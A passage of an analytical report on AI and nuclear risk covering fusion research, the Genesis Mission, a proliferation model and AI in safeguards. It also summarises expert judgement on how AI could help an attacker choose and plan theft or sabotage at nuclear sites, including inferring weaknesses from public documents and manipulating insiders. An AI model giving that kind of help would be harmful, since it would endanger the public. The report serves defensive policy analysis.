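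Access to the literature produced a similar pattern. It raised the small model Gemma 4's score from 34.7 to about 49, while GPT-5.4's went from 63.2 to at most 64.5, a gain that could be chance. A strong general model seems to have learned most of what the open literature offers on these questions. It can't have learned unpublished results, and Radha and colleagues point out that fusion papers favour successful experiments, while scientists often document failed shots poorly. They suspect that some of the most valuable information is in those failures.

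Reactor engineers have begun similar work. *NuclearQAv2* (2026) tests several popular models on nuclear engineering questions that language models drafted from technical documents, and finds that performance varies with the type of question. *AutoSAM* (2026) describes an agent that writes input files for SAM, a code for analysing reactors, much as MADA's simulation agent does for fusion. Input files need careful checking because a reactor code may run with the wrong pipe diameter and still return a plausible answer.

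### The Genesis Mission and Prometheus

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme to speed up research with AI. The department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* sets out 26 goals. The one for nuclear energy is to develop and deploy reactors at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. The department plans to use surrogate models, AI agents, automated laboratories and digital twins (computer models of real machines, updated with live data from them).

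Prometheus, led by Idaho National Laboratory, is the main project for this goal. In July 2026 the department awarded it $60 million over three years, subject to Congress providing the money. Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) reports that this was the largest award among 278 selected projects. Industry has pledged more than $200 million. The work covers the design, licensing, manufacture, construction and operation of reactors. Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) also lists fuel fabrication and the management of old nuclear documents.

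Argonne National Laboratory, a partner in Prometheus, says the project team has already built a digital twin of an operating reactor, shown that AI can control a simulated small reactor, and installed a piece of AI-designed hardware in a test reactor. It says the team has also cut "engineering analysis from days to hours". Argonne doesn't identify the analysis in its summary or explain how anyone checked the faster answers, so the speedup is hard to compare with anything else.

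The project's targets are more informative because they show where its planners expect AI to help most. The planners want to make design and licensing ten times faster and manufacturing three times faster, but they expect to cut the total time to deployment only by half. A hypothetical reactor might take ten years, with four for design and licensing, two for manufacturing the parts and four for construction. At the target speeds, design and licensing would take about five months and manufacturing eight, but construction would still take four years, so the total would be about five years.

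The Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* calls for clearer metrics that outsiders could use to judge the programme's success. It notes that Genesis has 26 goals, while the Manhattan Project, to which the government compares it, had one.

Genesis covers weapons as well as energy. Power Magazine counts ten of the 26 challenges as nuclear. One is to integrate design and production for nuclear deterrence, another concerns materials for strategic deterrence, and a third concerns protecting nuclear materials from proliferation. HiddenLayer (2026), a security company taking part in Prometheus, says that Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories, is a partner. The government evidently expects the same methods to be useful for both weapons and energy.

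### What carries over to a newcomer

Some of the published gains in speed are in office work, such as programming, searching records or preparing documents, while others are in physics research, where AI lets scientists test more ideas in simulation. The table leaves out gains that are only planned or hoped for.

| Task | Compared with | Result | Who measured it | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
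| Building a simplified burn model | Spears's guess at a month or two for three people | About six hours | Spears, in Bubeck and colleagues | Programming and some physics |
| Predicting one simulation | A five-minute run of the code | About two microseconds, after some 3,000 training runs | Shachar and colleagues | Physics |
| Searching for a capsule design | No timed alternative | All twenty final designs ignite in simulation | Shachar and colleagues | Operating the codes |
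| Answering fusion questions | The same model before extra training | 10.7 points more out of 100 | Radha and colleagues, with AI judges | Knowledge and reasoning |
| Unspecified reactor analysis | "Days" | "Hours" | Argonne National Laboratory | Probably office work and simulation |

The table has no example of a faster way to produce nuclear material or manufacture a component. The closest is the part installed in the test reactor, but Argonne gives no time or cost for it.

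Help with office work is the easiest use of AI for another programme to copy, because much of it needs only a general model. GPT-5 was a commercial product, so an engineer in another country could have used it to save the same few days of programming. But some office tools depend on records that a new programme wouldn't have. NIF staff, for example, can now use fairly ordinary AI software to search more than 98,000 archived problem logs, covering 22 years of faults and repairs.

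AI methods that speed up physics simulations are harder to transfer. A surrogate model has to be trained on a simulation code, and its users need experiments to find the code's errors. Shachar and colleagues have released neither their software nor their data, and export controls cover some nuclear software. A state with its own reactor or fusion programme is in a better position than a small group. It could connect a commercial language model to its own codes, as the US laboratories did, and get something like MADA without developing the AI. But it would still have no weapons test data to check the results against.

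How much this matters depends on what the newcomer is trying to make. The US laboratories use AI on difficult problems, such as ageing plutonium and fusion capsules close to ignition. A crude first weapon is a simpler problem, and the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment produced a credible paper design with the unclassified computing of the 1960s. A lack of modern codes would therefore do little to stop a newcomer from producing a paper design. For the same reason, faster simulation would be of little help to a newcomer who still lacked the fissile material.

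Results at NIF depend heavily on manufacturing and equipment. In April 2025 the facility produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy, its highest yield so far, with a design that had previously given 5 megajoules. Livermore credits the 72 per cent increase to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser energy. Livermore has lowered the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules while workers refurbish worn optical modules. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) links this temporary limit to increasing damage to the optics. AI can suggest more designs than such a facility has time to test.

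Prometheus could eventually change this, because it is meant to speed up manufacturing and fuel fabrication as well as design. If the developers of such tools sold them abroad, a state that wants to keep open the option of building a weapon could buy them for a lawful reactor programme, and its engineers would gain experience by using them.

The project's work on old documents may matter more. Vilim (2026), in *Overview of NE Focus Areas in DOE's Genesis AI Initiative*, says it aims to turn legacy nuclear documents and data into "machine-usable knowledge". Engineers are recording decades of practical experience as data for reactor builders, and Bajema and Zarka saw turning such experience into data as one way AI could start to affect weapons work. Some of that experience, such as how to run a fuel plant or why a component failed, would also help a weapons programme that had to build similar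 facilities. How much of it reaches a newcomer will depend on who can use the finished system and which documents its developers include.

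## Materials, detection and a model of AI-assisted proliferation

Most published work on AI in nuclear science concerns design and simulation. If weapons-usable material is the main barrier to a bomb, as many specialists think, there is a limit to how much this work can help someone build one. That limit is strict for a terrorist group and looser for a government, which can build the plants that make the material but must avoid detection while doing so.

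### Why specialists think material is the main barrier

According to Bunn and Wier (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, the essential ingredients of a bomb barely exist in nature and are very difficult to make, but a crude bomb is easier to build than many people believe once someone has them. The US Department of Defense estimated in 1998 that producing the material accounts for 90 per cent of the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon. Material production also took more than 90 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget.

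Bunn and Wier answered sceptics who thought nuclear terrorism was nearly impossible. One had argued that a small group could hardly succeed where Iraq had failed despite its vast resources. Bunn and Wier replied that Iraq had spent its billions on producing material, so its failure is weak evidence about a group that already has some. They also pointed out that a military weapon has to be safe, reliable and small enough for a missile or aircraft, while a terrorist device does not have to meet any of these requirements.

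But a review essay from the same year, *Nuclear Terrorism*, calls the threat of terrorists building a crude weapon from scratch "greatly exaggerated", though not insignificant. Bunn and Wier themselves ranked such an attack among the hardest a group could attempt. They noted that there was no sign that either al-Qaeda or the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, the most capable groups to have tried, had put together what it needed.

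Lackner and Kara also see material as a non-state actor's chief obstacle. They drew on two online meetings and a series of consultations with AI developers and nuclear security experts in 2025. They cite Bunn and Wier on whether terrorists could build a crude device, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. But the argument has held up through nineteen years of better software because it rests on physics, since enriched uranium does not occur in nature.

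Producing the material takes a great deal of knowledge, so AI might remove more than the tenth of the difficulty that the Department of Defense's figure assigns to all the other work. Bunn and Wier describe how radiation makes faults in reprocessing plants extremely hard to fix, so that some commercial plants closed soon after opening, even in advanced nuclear states. Those countries had the money and the equipment but could not keep the plants running, which is partly a matter of expertise.

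### What this means for groups and for states

Bunn and Wier find it "virtually inconceivable" that a terrorist group could produce its own nuclear material. Bunn later repeated the point in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, reproduced on openparliament.ca. An AI model doesn't change this, because even with excellent advice a group would have no enrichment plant. It would have to obtain material that a state has already made, most likely by stealing it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI might help malicious actors overcome the physical, technical and logistical barriers to obtaining it. Getting material is therefore the step that matters most for a non-state actor, but the bottleneck argument doesn't establish that this step will stay difficult.

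A state can produce fissile material, but doing so is expensive, and AI could reduce some of the expense. Allison and Herzog suggest that language models may guide decisions about enrichment, reactors and reprocessing. They add that AI combined with 3D printing might let a country make parts it would otherwise have to import under trade controls. Participants at a January 2025 workshop, summarised in the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, also expected that AI may be used in enrichment and reprocessing. None of them had a measurement of how much AI would help.

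"Material, not knowledge" is thus a good summary of a terrorist group's problem but not of a state's. A state also has to worry about discovery, because producing material is hard to hide. Allison and Herzog use a formal model to examine whether AI will help states hide this work faster than it helps others find it.

### How the model works

Allison and Herzog published their model in the journal *Risk Analysis* in September 2025. They offer it as a way to structure the argument, not as a forecast. It compares two scores. One, $P(t)$, stands for technologies that help a state build a weapon and hide the work, such as AI, 3D printing and simulation software. The other, $D(t)$, stands for technologies that help outsiders find it, such as satellites, sensors and data analysis. The difference between them is the Relative Advantage Index:

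$$\text{RAI}(t) = P(t) - D(t)$$

A negative index means the detectors are ahead. Allison and Herzog start with $P(0) = 20$ and $D(0) = 50$, in arbitrary units, so the index begins at −30.

The proliferators' score follows an S-shaped curve, growing quickly at first and then levelling off:

$$P(t)=\frac{P_{\max}}{1+\left(\frac{P_{\max}}{P_0}-1\right)e^{-gt}}, \qquad P_{\max}=120$$

Here $g$ is the yearly growth rate. The ceiling, $P_{\max}$, represents the limits that physics and material production impose, however capable the design software becomes.

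The detectors' score, $D$, rises in steps because detection has tended to improve after a crisis, as it did after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. In the ordinary case, $D$ rises by 5 points in year three and 4 points in year seven.

The gap between the scores determines the probability of detection:

$$\Pr(D_t)=\pi_0+\frac{1-\pi_0}{1+\exp[\kappa\,\text{RAI}(t)+\theta]}, \qquad \pi_0=0.10,\ \kappa=0.4,\ \theta=0$$

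The floor, $\pi_0$, keeps the chance of detection at at least 10 per cent, since something may always reveal a programme. A larger $\kappa$ makes this chance fall more sharply as proliferators catch up.

Allison and Herzog then need a rate at which states attempt a secret programme, which they call the hazard:

$$\lambda(t)=\lambda_0\left[1+\eta\,\sigma\big(\beta[\text{RAI}(t)-\tau]\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

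The baseline, $\lambda_0$, is 0.05 attempts a year worldwide. The rest of the formula represents opportunism, in which states that would otherwise have held back make an attempt once they think nobody will notice. With $\eta=3$, $\beta=0.10$ and $\tau=40$, the rate can rise to four times the baseline. Setting $\eta$ to zero removes this effect.

Multiplying the rate of attempts by the chance of escaping detection, and adding up over $T$ years, gives the expected number of undetected attempts:

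$$R(T)=\int_0^T \lambda(t)\,\big[1-\Pr(D_t)\big]\,dt$$

### From a yearly rate to a ten-year probability

Allison and Herzog turn an expected number, $R$, into a probability by assuming that attempts follow a Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen independently at some average rate. The probability of at least one event is then one minus the probability of none, or $1-e^{-R}$.

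At the baseline rate of 0.05 attempts a year, the expected number of attempts over ten years is 0.5. The probability of no attempt is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61 per cent, so the probability of at least one is about 39 per cent. This is lower than 50 per cent because some decades would have more than one attempt, and the extra attempts raise the average without raising the chance that a decade has at least one. The calculation covers all attempts, including those that outsiders discover. For undetected attempts alone, $R(10)$ replaces the 0.5.

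### The six scenarios

Allison and Herzog combine three speeds of technological progress with two levels of investment in detection. In the slowest, "Limited AI", language models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, and the enabling technologies as a whole double every three years. The doubling time is about two years in "Disruptive AI" and seven months in "Transformative AI".

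Detection either improves at its ordinary pace or gets what they call a "moonshot", with three large upgrades of 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six and a steeper detection curve ($\kappa=0.6$). They suggest the moonshot could include AI-enhanced monitoring and new heat-sensing satellites. They run all six scenarios with and without opportunism. Each cell below gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years, followed by the probability of at least one.

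| Scenario | Growth rate per year | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.23 | 0.17 (16%) | 0.003 (0.3%) | 0.17 (16%) | 0.003 (0.3%) |
| Disruptive AI | 0.33 | 0.26 (23%) | 0.13 (12%) | 0.36 (30%) | 0.13 (12%) |
| Transformative AI | 1.19 | 0.40 (33%) | 0.39 (32%) | 1.44 (76%) | 0.90 (59%) |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection can contain the risk if technology advances at a moderate pace. If it advances very fast, they expect more from export controls, limits on the release of AI models, and efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

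The Limited AI row assumes a larger effect from AI than its name suggests. AI levels off, but the proliferators' score still quadruples in ten years, from 20 to about 80, and overtakes ordinary detection a little after year six. The model has no scenario in which AI adds nothing.

### What drives the results

In the model, the chance of detection depends mainly on whether proliferators lead. It is 98 per cent when they are ten points behind and 12 per cent when they are ten points ahead. Without opportunism, the expected number of undetected attempts is therefore very nearly the number of years for which proliferators lead, multiplied by 0.045 (the baseline rate times the 90 per cent chance of escaping detection). With ordinary detection, they lead for 3.7, 5.6 and 8.9 years of the decade in the three scenarios, which gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40 undetected attempts, within 0.01 of the published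 figures.

The main technical question in the model is therefore when $P$ overtakes $D$. Allison and Herzog build in the assumption that it eventually does by setting the ceiling on $P$ at 120, when even the moonshot only brings $D$ to 82. In the Limited AI scenario with the moonshot, their formula implies that proliferators catch up about four months after the ten years end, unless detection improves again. Allison and Herzog nevertheless write that proliferators never catch up in this scenario, where the moonshot appears to remove the risk almost entirely.

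The ceiling is also why the moonshot delays the crossover by only about four months in the Transformative AI scenario. With a ceiling of 80, the detectors would regain a narrow lead in year six even if the enabling technologies doubled every seven months. Allison and Herzog's robustness checks cover only ceilings between 100 and 140.

$P$ combines design, production and concealment into one number, so the model cannot distinguish an AI system that helps with paper designs from one that helps run an enrichment plant. Someone who believes material is the main barrier would choose a much lower ceiling and get a much less alarming result.

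### Measured and assumed inputs

Only the rate of attempts rests on a count of nuclear programmes.

| Input | Basis | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scores of 20 and 50 | Assumed, to reflect a consensus that detectors lead | Narrowing the gap by a fifth, by raising $P_0$, lifts the Limited AI risk from 0.17 to about 0.23 |
| Growth rate $g$ | Borrowed from 3D printing, computer chips and general AI progress | Sets the date when proliferators take the lead |
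| Ceiling $P_{\max}$ | Assumed | Guarantees that they eventually do |
| Detection slope $\kappa$ | Chosen to match an IAEA target of about 90 per cent detection | Small |
| Detection floor $\pi_0$ | Assumed | Small |
| Baseline rate $\lambda_0$ | A handful of past cases, plus judgement | Doubling it doubles the risk |
| Opportunism ($\eta$, $\beta$, $\tau$) | "Plausibility rather than precedent", in Allison and Herzog's words | Raises the Transformative AI risk from 0.40 to 1.44 |

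The growth rates do not measure the ability to hide a nuclear programme. For Disruptive AI, Allison and Herzog point to the 25 months between the releases of GPT-4 and o3. That gives little support to the claim that a state's ability to evade inspectors doubled over the same period.

For the baseline rate, Allison and Herzog count four secret efforts that came to light between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Leaving out the Iraqi and North Korean programmes, which began before 1991, gives two cases in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.2 by standard statistical methods. Across that range, the 0.40 for Transformative AI could be anything from 0.08 to 1.6. The count also omits any programme that nobody has found. As further support, they suppose that ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 per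 cent chance a year of starting a secret programme, which gives a rate of 0.05, but the 0.5 per cent is itself a judgement.

The detection formula is miscalibrated. Allison and Herzog say they chose $\kappa$ to match the IAEA target, but at today's assumed gap of −30 their formula gives a detection probability of almost exactly 100 per cent. The probability falls to 90 per cent only when proliferators are about five points behind. If outsiders missed one secret programme in ten, the baseline rate alone would produce 0.05 undetected attempts a decade. The estimate of 0.003 for Limited AI with a moonshot is far lower because the formula starts from near-perfect detection.

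The paper also has smaller errors. An earlier version of the detection formula in the paper has a sign reversed, so detection becomes more likely as proliferators pull ahead. Allison and Herzog also write that the rate of attempts doubles when proliferators lead by about 45 points, but the formula gives 33. They used o3 to help check the derivations and take responsibility for the result themselves. These errors don't change the ranking of the scenarios, but they are a reason not to rely on the second decimal place.

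Allison and Herzog's sensitivity tests identify opportunism and the detection floor as the strongest influences on the result. They have a sound case for opportunism, at least when technology advances fast, but a weak one for the floor. They write that raising the floor from 0.10 to 0.15 halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but in their formula this lowers the chance of escaping detection only from 90 to 85 per cent once proliferators are well ahead, which cuts the risk by about 6 per cent. Their tests also vary six inputs but omit the baseline rate, to which the result is proportional. The baseline rate and opportunism both describe political decisions, so how often governments decide to try for a bomb affects the result at least as much as anything about AI.

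### If states influence one another

Allison and Herzog concede that real decisions to seek nuclear weapons are not independent of one another, although the Poisson process requires them to be. A government may start a programme because it suspects that a rival has one.

If undetected attempts cluster but their expected number stays at 0.40 per decade, fewer decades will have any attempts, but those that do will have more on average. Suppose attempts always came in pairs. There would be 0.20 pairs per decade on average, so the probability of at least one attempt would be 18 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if attempts were independent. But the probability of two or more new secret programmes would also be 18 per cent, compared with only about 6 per cent if attempts were independent.

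Rivalry could also raise the average, if one state's attempt provokes other states to try. Exposing one programme might lower it, by alerting inspectors to the suppliers and methods that others use. The model includes neither effect. Allison and Herzog suggest combining it with models of strategic behaviour.

It also covers only detection, which doesn't necessarily stop a programme. North Korea is one of the four cases they count as discovered, and it has nuclear weapons today.

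### AI in inspections

No one has measured anything comparable to $D(t)$, but there are some figures on how AI helps inspectors, who have a great deal to look at. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

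The clearest published gain is in reviewing camera footage. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, reviews recordings from nuclear sites to check that nobody has moved material without declaring it. According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), a new AI tool can reduce the number of events that need close human review over six months from 700 to 11.

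*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool works. Ready-made image recognition is of limited use because no existing software has been trained to recognise the relevant objects, and both the objects and the activities vary between facilities. The tool therefore trains a separate small classifier for each camera and area of interest. The classifier sits on top of a general vision model and only has to detect whether something relevant is happening. To save inspectors from labelling thousands of images, the software selects the ones most useful for training, has inspectors label those, and extends the labels to similar images.

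The 98 per cent figure comes from the tool's developer, the Joint Research Centre, which is the European Commission's science service. The centre says the tool still spots everything that matters, but doesn't say how many relevant events the test included or how many the tool missed. Readers need the miss rate to judge the tool, because software that discarded all 700 events would cut the work by 100 per cent but miss every relevant event.

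Other projects are at an earlier stage. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) tried out general models that handle both text and images, so that a reviewer can search footage with a written prompt. They ran the software overnight during a training exercise and showed participants the results on the last day. The participants liked it, which is encouraging but isn't evidence of accuracy. Because training images are also scarce, researchers at Sandia built a dataset of real and computer-generated pictures of uranium containers, described in *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*.

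### AI in the search for secret sites

IAEA cameras are installed in facilities that a state has declared, so the 98 per cent figure has little bearing on the hidden programmes in Allison and Herzog's model. Saving inspectors' time could help indirectly if they use it to look for undeclared sites.

Analysts use satellite images, trade records and environmental samples to find undeclared sites. Allison and Herzog report early promise in software that searches satellite images for heat from nuclear facilities, but note that states disguise the signs. The IAEA workshop recommended that the agency develop its own benchmarks for satellite analysis, to test AI under the conditions its analysts face.

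Such tests would need to count false alarms as well as misses. In an invented example, software examines 10,000 industrial sites, one of which hides a secret plant, and classifies 99 per cent of them correctly. It will probably flag the plant, along with about 100 ordinary factories. Analysts would then have about 100 sites to check instead of 10,000, but a flag alone would not justify accusing a government. The workshop's report accordingly rules out using AI to replace analysts and inspectors or to recommend the agency's conclusions about a state.

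The Open Nuclear Network's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Convergence with Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards* describes research that uses machine learning to match separated plutonium to the type of reactor that produced it. The researchers reported high accuracy in their tests. The method could help investigators work out where plutonium came from, but only after a sample has been seized.

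Money constrains all of this. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists AI tools among the capabilities for which the agency is seeking resources, while commercial investment pays for the general models that a proliferator might use. That supports Allison and Herzog's worry that detection will lag. But inspectors can use the same commercial progress. The Euratom tool is built on a pretrained vision model, and *FatCat* uses general models of text and images. If such methods also prove reliable for satellite images and trade data, part of $D$ would grow along with AI instead of only after the next crisis.

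## Theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear facilities

IAEA inspectors check whether governments are misusing their own nuclear material. Protecting that material from thieves and saboteurs is a separate task, called nuclear security, which is each state's own responsibility. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), hundreds of tons of uranium and plutonium exist in 22 countries. A terrorist group couldn't produce such material, so AI would bring the group closer to a bomb mainly by making theft easier.

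### From weapon design to site security

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a non-governmental organisation, brought AI developers and nuclear security experts together to discuss this problem. The two communities had had little contact. Lackner and Kara, who wrote the Vienna Center's report on the discussions, note that AI developers had produced useful advice on biological weapons but paid less attention to nuclear ones. They suggest that developers expected to make little progress without nuclear expertise and access to secret information.

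The organisers partly avoided the secrecy problem by asking about the protection of sites and materials instead of the design of weapons, since people can consider whether a chatbot could help someone plan a theft without knowing how a bomb works. In its account of the discussions, the Frontier Model Forum writes that studying sites avoids the need for highly classified knowledge, but that much of the critical information about site security is also sensitive or classified. AI companies therefore struggle to design realistic tests here too. These secrets are probably easier to work around, because a security expert can describe a general type of threat without naming a site or explaining its defences.

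The new focus also excludes a large part of the proliferation problem, because better fences and guards do not stop a government from producing its own nuclear material.

### The 2025 workshops

The participants met online in July and October 2025. In December the Vienna Center and the Frontier Model Forum held a half-day meeting and a panel discussion, with speakers from the Forum, the IAEA, the police organisation INTERPOL and the Austrian Institute of Technology.

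The nuclear security experts consistently named two outcomes as the worst. One was the theft of nuclear material in a form and quantity that might be usable in a nuclear device. The other was sabotage that released enough radiation from a nuclear facility to severely harm people and the environment. Each state sets its own threshold for unacceptable radiological consequences, but the term generally means harm to people outside the site.

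Lackner and Kara did not cover smaller attacks or facilities that hold strong radioactive sources but no nuclear material, although they think the same reasoning applies to those facilities. Their analysis therefore leaves out much of the concern about dirty bombs. They also excluded flaws in the AI systems that nuclear facilities use, which will matter more if projects such as Prometheus succeed in bringing AI into reactor operations.

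The findings are expert judgement. Participants discussed what AI might do for an attacker, and neither Lackner and Kara nor the Frontier Model Forum report testing it. The Forum, an industry body, paid for the workshops. Lackner and Kara describe their work as independent research and the findings as their own. But Kara spoke at the December panel as the Forum's AI safety manager, so one of the report's two authors worked for its funder when it came out.

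### Three phases of an attack

Lackner and Kara divide an attack on a nuclear facility into target selection, planning and execution.

An attacker choosing a target compares facilities by what they contain and how well their operators protect them. The experts worried most that AI models could gather large amounts of detailed public information and draw useful conclusions from it. A model might infer facts that an operator had withheld, or recognise a weakness that a non-specialist would miss.

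In the planning phase, the attacker works out what to do and acquires the necessary skills. A model could provide specialist knowledge, draw lessons from past attacks and compare possible plans. It could also write convincing messages to deceive or recruit employees. On the scale described earlier, this help ranges from combining scattered sources to fitting a plan to one person's means.

The experts expected AI to help less with carrying out the theft or sabotage itself. A model might write code for a cyber-attack, alone or in support of a physical attack, or produce false data to mislead staff. But Lackner and Kara point out that at the highest-risk facilities an attacker would probably still need physical access.

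The experts generally agreed that AI would help most with target selection and planning, because these depend on gathering and processing information. They expected it to make familiar kinds of attack faster and better aimed, and thought it less likely to create entirely new kinds. The Forum therefore describes AI as a possible "accelerant" of existing threats.

### Physical access and insiders

Even with good advice, a thief has to get past armed guards, reach the nuclear material, remove it and escape with it. The Forum considers these physical barriers an advantage that nuclear security has over biosecurity and cybersecurity.

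Insiders weaken this argument. An employee with legitimate access has already passed some of the barriers, and Lackner and Kara, like the Forum, say AI might make it easier to manipulate staff. Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, collected the views of fifteen experts from US national laboratories, one of whom called the insider threat "one of the most severe concerns to nuclear security globally". None of this shows that AI makes employees easier to recruit. A model can write a persuasive message, but the recruit still has to be willing to commit a serious crime.

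The British authorities have paid more attention to cyber-attacks. The *National Risk Register 2026*, the public version of the UK government's assessment of the most serious risks to the country, has an entry on malicious attacks against civil nuclear sites. The entry warns that AI can automate cyber-attacks and make them easier to launch, according to *UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats* (Pashby, 2026). The energy company EDF pointed out that the entry's scenario is a disruption to normal operations while investigators confirm that safety and security systems are unaffected. EDF has an obvious interest in reassuring the public, but it was quoting the register. This scenario is far less serious than the sabotage that worried the workshop experts.

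### Layered protection and the graded approach

Nuclear security rests on two long-standing principles. Layered protection, also called defence in depth, means that a site has several independent barriers, so an intruder who defeats one still faces the others. The graded approach gives the strictest protection to the most dangerous targets, above all weapons-usable material.

Suppose a museum protects a painting with three independent layers of security, and a burglar who knows nothing about them has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each. His chance of getting past all three is one in a thousand. If better information doubles his chance at each layer, his overall chance rises eightfold to eight in a thousand, but he would still fail more than 99 per cent of the time. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one key gets him through all three, he needs only that key, which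 is why Lackner and Kara worry about models that could identify a single cause of failure shared by several systems.

The barriers also delay an intruder, and they only need to do so for long enough after an alarm for guards to arrive. If a museum's guards need ten minutes, they will catch a burglar who takes twelve but miss one whose careful plan gets him out in eight. Better planning can therefore weaken protection without breaking any particular barrier.

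Operators restrict information about layouts, transport schedules and security systems partly because an attacker who lacks it has to guess at each layer of security and may lose time on the wrong plan.

Secrecy also matters to the graded approach because countries differ in their capacity to protect material. If every country applied the approach perfectly, a poorly protected site would usually have little worth stealing. In practice, two sites with equally dangerous contents may not be equally secure. Secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to tell which is less secure, and the experts feared AI would make this kind of comparison easier.

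### Public information about nuclear sites

The civilian nuclear industry also publishes a great deal about itself in regulatory applications, environmental assessments and legal proceedings. Speakers at the December panel considered the amount of public information a key difference between nuclear sites and other critical infrastructure. People who live near a proposed reactor need such documents to question its safety or oppose its construction.

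The Forum suggests that this openness posed less risk when people often had to request the documents and read through them by hand. Lackner and Kara similarly judge that the material is too extensive and technical for most attackers to use without a machine's help. The work of reading it therefore gave sites some protection, which language models could weaken because they are good at this kind of reading.

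Official guidance has been slow to address this aggregation problem. StJohn-Green, in *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*, explains that the IAEA's existing guide concentrates on keeping individual documents confidential. A draft replacement recognises that a collection of harmless documents can itself be sensitive. StJohn-Green presents AI as a reason for the change, but he describes its abilities in almost the same words as the Forum, so his paper provides little independent support for the Forum's concern.

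The draft's principle is sensible but hard to apply. An official reviewing a new document would have to consider how it might combine with everything already public, including documents about similar facilities elsewhere. Withdrawing old documents would not remove the copies others have saved, and it would deprive independent engineers of material they could use to find safety faults. Lackner and Kara suggest that states may need to discuss the right balance between transparency and security, but they don't call for a general retreat into secrecy.

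### Doubts about what recent models add

Some workshop experts doubted that the latest models add much, because older software could already sift large amounts of data quickly. Lackner and Kara report that this remains uncertain. The Forum calls its list of worrying capabilities preliminary and says only that AI could "theoretically" erode existing protection.

Older search tools could find every page that mentioned a particular pump, but a language model can also explain what the pump does. Experiments are needed to show whether that makes a beginner's plan any better. Researchers have tested volunteers on a smuggling scenario, but choosing and attacking a protected site is a different task.

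A fairer test of the workshop's main concern would measure how much AI helps volunteers draw conclusions about an invented facility from an invented set of public documents. Security experts could mark the conclusions without knowing who had used AI. The Forum wants to develop tests that need no secret information, and an invented site might make that possible.

The experts were also judging 2025 models, and Lackner and Kara warn that new capabilities may bring new risks. Later warnings have come mainly from cybersecurity specialists. Rob Demain, who runs e2e-assure, a company that sells protection against cyberattacks, told Pashby's magazine in July 2026 that newer tools such as Anthropic's Mythos had increased the risk to critical infrastructure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical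 infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Both warnings concern infrastructure in general, and a successful attack on a plant's office computers would not give anyone access to its nuclear material.

### Recommendations for operators, regulators and developers

Lackner and Kara argue that a fixed checklist can't keep up with AI. They recommend that operators and regulators work on five areas:

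- Data management should take account of what a model could infer from the information a site stores or publishes.
- Security reviews should consider physical protection, computer systems and safety together, since one failure may affect all three.
- Cyber defences should anticipate attackers who use AI to write code or carry out tasks with little supervision.
- Supply-chain checks should allow for impostors who use AI to pose as trusted suppliers.
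- Staff training should cover deception and recruitment by AI, and software should help to detect fraudulent messages.

Most of this advice is good practice with or without AI, so it is easier to justify while the size of the AI risk remains unknown. Regulators can also act on it now, because the IAEA is revising its nuclear security recommendations for the first time in more than a decade. NTI's *Strengthening IAEA Nuclear Security Guidance at a Pivotal Moment* calls for the revision to strengthen protection against insiders and improve information and computer security.

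Lackner and Kara want AI developers to stop their models from reconstructing sensitive non-public information, such as a facility's layout. The Forum proposes that developers, governments and civil society groups agree on the most plausible threats. Developers could also tell nuclear specialists what current models can and can't do. Lackner and Kara suggest that civil society groups with links to both communities, such as the Vienna Center, organise regular, informal meetings where the two sides could share sensitive information without attribution.

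More controversially, Lackner and Kara conclude that responsibility will fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear security community. The Forum similarly suggests that it may be better to focus on testing and strengthening sites than on AI capabilities. These conclusions suit the companies behind the Forum, but there is a good argument for them. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its trained parameters) and disable its safeguards, so a site's security can't depend on every model refusing to help. Operators therefore have reason to plan for attackers using AI without safeguards, but this doesn't reduce what the developers of closed models can reasonably do to prevent misuse.

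Operators can also use AI for defence. Most of the experts Baweja and colleagues consulted gave priority to physical security monitoring, such as video surveillance and alarm assessment, and support for cybersecurity was similar. The experts disagreed about language models. Some thought the models could summarise incident reports or invent training exercises, but one saw "no clear use case" yet, and several worried about false information. Another expert, who had tested commercial video software against simulated intrusions, found that comparing the products' rates of correct detections and false alarms requires careful methods.

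## What developers and governments have tested

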